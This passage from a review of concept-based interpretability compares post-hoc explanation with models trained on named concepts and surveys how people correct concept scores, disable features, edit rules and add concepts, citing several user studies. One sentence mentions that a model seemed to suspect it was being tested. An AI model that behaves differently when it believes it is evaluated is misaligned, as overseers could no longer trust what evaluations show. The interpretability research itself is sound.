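Madsen and colleagues begin their case against post-hoc explanation by objecting that ordinary training doesn't make a model's variables match human ideas. They propose training models to meet five conditions instead. The variables in an explanation must be part of the model's computation, and their scores must predict what happens when someone changes them. Those changes must be of a kind that occurred in training. The descriptions must be accurate, and the concepts must account for a stated share of the output, with the residual reported.

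Steerling-8B meets the first condition by design, and its scores exactly predict the effect of changing the final sum. The last two conditions are matters of degree. A concept contribution of 0.876 and a match of 3.77 out of 5 are encouraging, but the first figure includes unnamed concepts and the second comes from a judge model.

The researchers also argue that training can produce many models that perform equally well but work differently inside, so even a faithful post-hoc explanation describes only the one model that training happened to produce. In their approach, the list of named concepts and the attribution method stay the same across training runs. This makes explanations easier to compare, but two models could still give the same concept very different weight, and their unnamed concepts could have nothing in common. However, if two models reach the same rating for different reasons,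 their explanations should differ.

The strongest practical reason to use post-hoc methods is that people need to explain models that already exist. Steerling-8B's main training ran on 320 processors for about 21 days, after Guide Labs had labelled the training data. A restaurant chain that wants to know why its current chatbot insulted a customer can't wait for a new model, and an explanation of the new model wouldn't tell the chain why the current one did it.

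A fixed list of concepts can also omit the ones that matter most. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the Atlas concepts mostly describe the content of documents. A model's reasoning may depend on something that documents rarely discuss, such as the unspoken suspicion of being tested that Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to have. One of Steerling-8B's unnamed concepts might represent such a suspicion, but someone would have to find and name that concept post hoc.

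Shani argues for designing concepts into language models but sees a similar risk, that concepts fixed too early could make a model lose distinctions it would otherwise have learned. Shani also points out that building concepts into a model doesn't settle whether the model represents them or only something correlated with them. Post-hoc methods require no change to a model, but they offer the weakest guarantee that what they find is really there.

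The two approaches can therefore work together. Named concepts can answer the questions people expect to ask, and post-hoc searches can look for what the unnamed concepts and the residual contain. Shani notes that no shared benchmark covers both approaches, so it is harder to say which gives more faithful explanations. Edited reviews like those in CEBaB could provide one. Researchers could change only what a review says about the service, then check whether Steerling-8B's concept contributions predict the change in its output better than a post-hoc explanation does for an otherwise identical model without the concept module.

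## How people correct and use concept-based models

When a model predicts through named concepts, people can correct mistakes they notice in those concepts. For example, a restaurant owner could correct a concept's score for one review, switch off a concept that shouldn't affect ratings, rewrite a rule, or add a missing concept. Researchers have built systems for all four kinds of correction. In tests with people, such corrections sometimes improved the results and sometimes made them worse.

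### Correcting a concept score

A concept bottleneck computes its prediction from concept scores alone, so a person can overwrite a score and have the model recompute the prediction. If the last step is linear, changing the score of concept $j$ from $c_j$ to $\tilde{c}_j$ changes the prediction by

$$w_j(\tilde{c}_j - c_j),$$

where $w_j$ is the concept's weight. Suppose that the made-up bottleneck for the lobster review had misread "rude" and given service a score of 0.3 instead of −0.9. The table shows what happens when the owner corrects it, starting from the same constant of 3.0 stars as before.

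| Concept | Weight | Score | Contribution | Corrected score | New contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| food | 1.0 | 0.9 | +0.90 | 0.9 | +0.90 |
| service | 0.9 | 0.3 | +0.27 | −0.9 | −0.81 |
| ambiance | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.48 | 0.8 | +0.48 |
| noise | 0.3 | 0.1 | +0.03 | 0.1 | +0.03 |
| Predicted stars | | | 4.68 | | 3.60 |

To make the correction, the owner only has to know that the waiter was rude, not what rating the review deserves. But the correction applies only to this review, and the model may make the same mistake on the next review that describes a rude waiter.

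It also isn't obvious which number to enter. An owner who thinks in terms of positive and negative would probably choose −1, which gives 3.51 stars. Entering −1 suits a model whose last step was trained on correct concept values, but a last step trained on the model's own imperfect scores may rarely have received −1 as an input. Correcting a concept can make the prediction worse because of concept leakage. If the service score also carried information about the review's general tone, overwriting it would delete that information.

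### Do corrections help people decide?

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested corrections with 705 people recruited online. In the text study, 363 participants judged whether emails were fraudulent or legitimate. In the image study, 342 participants decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each model used six concepts, such as "time pressure" and "reply request" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. Each participant judged ten items, chosen so that the model was right about eight of them. The researchers did not tell participants whether their answers were correct.

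| Help from the model | Accuracy, emails | Accuracy, birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people can change | 83% | 83% |

On emails, participants did better with any of the three kinds of help than with none, but the differences among the three were not significant. Seeing the concepts seemed to help people catch the model's mistakes. When the model's label was wrong, participants who saw the concepts but couldn't change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label.

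Letting participants change concept values added little on emails. They changed 22% of the wrong values but also 9% of the right ones, compared with 33% and 5% on birds. A value counted as wrong if it differed from the label in the data set, though whether an email creates time pressure, for example, is partly a matter of opinion. If 10 of the 60 values a participant saw were wrong, the participant would fix about two errors on emails while changing four or five correct values, and fix about three on birds while changing two or three correct values. This may be why email judgments with at least one change were no more accurate than those without (82% and 83%), while bird judgments with at least one change were more accurate (88% and 79%).

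The result for birds is also less certain than it looks, because participants decided when to make changes. In both studies, about a third of those who could change concepts never did. With everyone included, changeable concepts were not significantly better than the label alone. Without the people who never changed a concept, accuracy on birds rose from 83% to 86%, which was just significantly better than the label alone (p = 0.049). Bogani and colleagues doubt that the remaining participants were simply more motivated, because leaving out such people made no comparable difference on emails. But extra effort might help only on an unfamiliar task.

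Concept bottlenecks are recommended for tasks where people are unsure of the answer but can easily check the concepts. Restaurant reviews meet only the second condition. An owner can easily tell whether a review complains about a waiter, but can usually also estimate its star rating.

### Switching off hidden features

Correcting one text at a time doesn't repair the model. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) lets people permanently switch off parts of a classifier. The classifiers were small neural networks with 30 hidden features, each responding to phrases of two to four words. For each feature, people see a word cloud of the training phrases that activate it, with larger type for phrases that activate it more strongly. They say which class the phrases fit, or that the phrases could fit either.

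Ten crowdworkers judge each cloud. If the majority doesn't choose the class that the feature supports in the model, the program disables the feature. The class probabilities are then

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl((W \odot Q)f + b\bigr),$$

where $f$ lists the feature values, $W$ contains the weights that connect features to classes, and $b$ is a constant for each class. $Q$ is a table of ones with a column of zeros for each disabled feature, and $\odot$ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. Afterwards, the last layer trains again on the original data so that the remaining features can make up for the loss.

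The table shows results for two tasks, averaged over three classifiers. The gender gaps measure how much error rates differ between men and women, so lower is better.

| Task | Features disabled | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse, from a biography | 11.3 of 30 | Gender gap in false positives | 0.250 | 0.163 |
| Surgeon or nurse, from a biography | 11.3 of 30 | Gender gap in false negatives | 0.338 | 0.149 |
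| Christianity or atheism, trained on newsgroup posts | 14.3 of 30 | F1 on newsgroup posts | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| Christianity or atheism, trained on newsgroup posts | 14.3 of 30 | F1 on web pages | 0.731 | 0.799 |

The religion classifier had learned to associate names such as Keith and Schneider with atheism. These names were common in the newsgroup posts but useless on web pages, so removing them made the classifier slightly worse on newsgroup posts and better on web pages. Similarly, a classifier trained on clothing reviews treated "my … year old" as a sign of a positive review, because parents often wrote that their child loved something. Disabling this and five other features slightly improved its performance on reviews of music, restaurants and other products.

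On abusive language, the method increased gender bias after the crowdworkers' choices disabled 12 of 30 features. Many of the remaining features responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible", which the workers had reasonably judged relevant to abuse but which also mention a gender. One annotator then disabled every feature that involved gendered words, 18 on average. This lowered nearly all the bias measures but also reduced F1, by 4% on the original data set and 1% on another. Each feature could only be switched on or off as a whole, so nobody could keep "terrible" and discard "girls".

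People can also misread what a feature does. Some workers thought a word cloud from a restaurant-review classifier looked positive, but the model used the feature it represented as evidence for a negative review. The workers' ratings were still informative overall. Disabling the ten features they rated worst slightly improved F1 on restaurant reviews and slightly reduced it on product reviews. Disabling the ten they rated best hurt performance far more.

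### Editing rules

A model made of readable rules gives people more precise control. Yang, Kandogan and colleagues (2019), in *HEIDL*, present a system for editing rules that a neural network has learned. Each rule combines predicates, which are simple tests of a sentence's meaning or grammar. A made-up rule for restaurant reviews could be

$$\text{service complaint} \leftarrow \text{doer is staff} \wedge \text{verb of neglect}.$$

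It would match "Our waiter ignored us". If the owner dropped the first predicate, it would also match sentences unrelated to the staff, such as "My husband forgot our anniversary".

The user sees a list of rules, each with its accuracy on the training data and up to eight matching sentences, half of them correct matches and half false alarms. A "playground" lets the user add or drop predicates and see which sentences the change affects. The finished model consists only of the rules the user approves, so the rules explain it exactly. It labels a sentence if any of them applies.

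Four data scientists at IBM used HEIDL to find contract sentences about communication between the parties. They started with 188 weighted rules learned from 28,174 sentences in IBM contracts, and each spent about 30 minutes choosing and editing rules. The test used sentences from non-IBM contracts.

| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| All 188 weighted rules, unedited | 0.67 |
| Rules from all four people | 0.55 |
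| Rules from three people, average | 0.52 |
| Neural network without rules | 0.44 |
| Best rules, chosen automatically | 0.41 |
| Rules from one person, average | 0.32 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that the four people's combined rules beat the neural network by 25%. But the average person working alone did worse than the network, and the unedited rules did better than any team. Editing made the rules easier to read, because each person kept only five to eight and these had no weights. For a contract lawyer who has to defend each decision, that may be worth a lower score.

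The averages also depended a lot on one participant, whose rules subsumed those of the others in every combination, according to Yang and colleagues. If so, that person alone would have scored about 0.55, and the average rises with team size partly because larger teams are more likely to include that expert.

### Adding and redefining concepts

People can also change the list of concepts itself. *Concept Induction* (Lam, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) presents LLooM, a tool in which a language model proposes concepts for a collection of texts and an analyst revises them. The language model first condenses each text into short bullet points. A clustering algorithm then groups similar points from different texts, and the language model proposes concepts based on patterns within each group. Each concept has a name and a criterion phrased as a question. For restaurant reviews, a concept might be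 "Rude staff", with the criterion "Does the text complain about how staff behaved?" The language model applies each criterion to every text, choosing from five answers that range from "strongly agree" (1) to "strongly disagree" (0). LLooM can then repeat the search on texts that match no concept or only very general ones.

The analyst can add a concept by writing a name and a criterion, or edit, merge or split existing ones. An owner might split "Service problems" into rude staff and slow service. The tool then scores the texts again. A full run on a sample of about 200 texts cost $1.44 on average, mostly for scoring, and took about 14 minutes.

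Two researchers tried LLooM on data they had already published about. One was studying hostility between political parties in Facebook posts. This researcher narrowed LLooM's concept "Policy-related" to "Crisis", for posts that mention a crisis due to a policy, and quickly found a group of very hostile posts. The other researcher was working with research abstracts and added a concept for artificial intelligence. It picked up papers that never use the term, including one that mentions only "object recognition". One researcher rated 18 of LLooM's 20 concepts as helpful, and the other rated all 16 as helpful. For BERTopic, a common method that describes groups of texts with keywords, the figures were 5 of 8 and 8 of 12.

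These sessions show that experts like working with such concepts, but Lam and colleagues didn't measure whether the experts' changes made the concepts more accurate. When they compared the language model's scoring with human labels, it was right 91% of the time overall, but only 70% of the texts it assigned to a concept belonged there. In four example analyses, LLooM's concepts covered an average of 93% of the texts, compared with 78% for BERTopic. The difference depends partly on how general the concepts are, since a concept such as "Restaurant experience" would cover every review.

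A similar workflow defines the human step more clearly. In *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing*, Kubli (2025) had the language model Llama 3 summarise sentences about AI from 133 debates in the European Parliament. The model then proposed concepts from overlapping batches of summaries, so as not to miss anything. This produced 83 ways of framing AI, which Kubli reviewed with examples of each and cut to 11. Llama 3 then assigned sentences to these 11 with 79% accuracy.

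Kubli credits the human step with improving the classification, but the published accuracies are all for the final lists, so they don't show how large the improvement was. Some entries in the final list also still overlap. For example, a sentence about a dangerous weakness in an AI system could fit "AI Risks", "AI Concerns" and "AI Limitations".

LLooM and Kubli's workflow describe texts, not models. If LLooM finds "Rude staff" in many reviews that a classifier gave low ratings, the classifier may still have based those ratings on something else in the reviews. To use the concept as an explanation, someone has to connect it to the classifier's output, for instance by changing only the staff's behaviour in the reviews and checking whether the predicted ratings change. Someone could also train a bottleneck model that predicts from LLooM's scores, but this explains the new classifier rather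 than the old one.

### How giving feedback affects trust

Correcting a model could also change what people think of it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, tested this in three experiments with systems that were 80% accurate throughout. Because the systems never learned from the feedback, the researchers could separate the effect of giving feedback from the effect of using a better system. Many participants nevertheless believed the systems were learning.

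In the first experiment, 107 people checked whether a system had found the faces in photographs. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also corrected it by deleting and drawing boxes. Those who drew boxes had a more negative view of how the system had changed over time. Their trust in the system and its perceived accuracy were not significantly lower (p = 0.050 for accuracy), although according to the abstract, feedback reduced both. An earlier study by the same research group had found both effects.

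In the other two experiments, a classifier labeled text passages as coming from a history or a computer science textbook and listed the five words that had contributed most to each label. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the label and rated the words, and others did both and also chose better words. Neither the 144 crowdworkers nor the 94 students showed any effect of feedback on trust, perceived accuracy or how relevant they found the words.

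In every group, though, the true accuracy stayed the same while people's estimates of it fell for images and rose for text. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that a missed face is an obvious error, whereas the choice of important words is partly subjective, so people may have gradually accepted the classifier's reasoning. They acknowledge that the experiments differed in other ways, including how much explanation the system gave. Participants also edited words, not concepts. Correcting concepts could have either effect, because some are fairly objective, such as whether a review mentions a rude waiter, while others may be more subjective, such as whether the reviewer liked the ambiance.

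The email and bird studies hint at a similar drawback. Participants who used the changeable concepts agreed less that the system could outperform a novice than those who saw only labels. This was one of eight questions about trust, and overall trust did not differ significantly. A decline in trust can be appropriate, since people who notice that a model gets concepts wrong should trust it less. But because people's estimates can change even when the model hasn't, developers can't use them to judge whether corrections are working.

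### The cost of human labels

Most of these systems need many human judgments. With ten workers per feature, FIND takes 300 judgments for a classifier with 30 features. The standard version of BERT has 768 features in its last hidden layer, so it would take 7,680 judgments. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest switching off larger components in such models, but a larger component is more likely to combine useful and harmful patterns.

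Another way to save effort is active learning, in which a program selects the examples whose labels would improve it the most. *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applies it to images in a system called ConceptExtract. For example, a user who suspects that shadows cause errors in a road-scene model labels a few image patches as shadow or not shadow. A small network learns the concept from the model's hidden states, and the user then labels more patches, especially those that the network classifies confidently but wrongly. The researchers report that this produced accurate concepts with less labelling than random selection or ordinary active learning. Unlike LLooM, ConceptExtract connects its concepts to a model, using TCAV scores and the model's errors.

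*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) combines a few expert labels with a vision-language model, which represents images and text in a shared space. The method spreads each expert label to images with similar representations and estimates how uncertain the result is. The expert then answers questions about the most uncertain concepts. The table compares the method's concept F1, using expert labels on 340 images, with the best F1 among three methods that use only a vision-language model.

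| Images | Vision-language model only | With 340 labelled images | Share of training images labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated shapes | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.7% |
| Faces | 0.58 | 0.69 | 1.4% |
| Skin lesions | 0.42 | 0.67 | 4.8% |
| Birds | 0.79 | 0.82 | 7.0% |

The gain is largest where the vision-language model is weak, presumably because an expert can add little when the automatic labels are already good. The same idea could work for text, because language models also give similar texts similar hidden states, but these results are only for images.

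### Disagreement and mistaken experts

More labels don't help much if people disagree about what the concept means. For each of three data sets, Kubli had two trained assistants label a sample and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.60 for a list of 11 ways of framing AI and 0.51 for a similar list about encryption, where the assistants chose the same label only 56% of the time.

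Kubli dealt with disagreement by dropping every text on which the assistants differed. This left 335 of 600 newspaper paragraphs about encryption and 675 of 1,000 newsgroup articles. Dropping the ambiguous texts produces clean labels but makes the test easier. Kubli describes the language model's 65% accuracy on the newsgroup topics as comparable to the assistants' 68%, although the model was scored only on the articles the assistants agreed on, and the 68% is the assistants' rate of agreement on all the articles.

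FIND instead takes a majority vote, which keeps the difficult cases and cancels out individual slips but can't correct a mistake that most people make. The crowdworkers who judged "these girls are terrible" weren't careless, and a hundred of them would probably have given the same result. The stricter rule worked better because it specified what the annotator should look for.

An expert can also be wrong where the model is right. Suppose a model correctly detects whether a review complains about service 90% of the time, an owner who skims the reviews does so 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Only the model is right in 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of reviews, and only the owner is right in 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%, so the model is right in about 69% of their disagreements. If the owner always overrode the model, accuracy would fall from 90% to 80%. Corrections help only if people know which cases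 they judge better than the model. The participants in the bird study seem to have known this better than those in the email study. Bogani and colleagues also cite work on bottlenecks that learn when to leave a concept to an expert who may be inaccurate.

### Plausible concepts that the model doesn't use

People tend to add concepts that make sense to them, which may not be the ones that affect the model's predictions most. An owner might add "waiting time" to a bottleneck and correct its scores, but if its weight is 0.01, changing a score from −1 to 1 moves the prediction by only 0.02 stars. Showing the weight next to each score would reveal this. In the email and bird studies, the prediction updated after each change, so participants could see which concepts affected it.

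Models that don't predict through named concepts give no such warning. FIND partly avoids the problem because it starts from features the classifier already uses, and the weights show which class each one supports. But its users judge whether a feature ought to matter, and the program then changes the classifier to match their judgments. The new classifier relies on features that look more sensible, which is often what its developers want, but it doesn't explain past decisions. A nurse who asks why last year's version classified him as a surgeon needs an explanation of that version, including the features since switched off.
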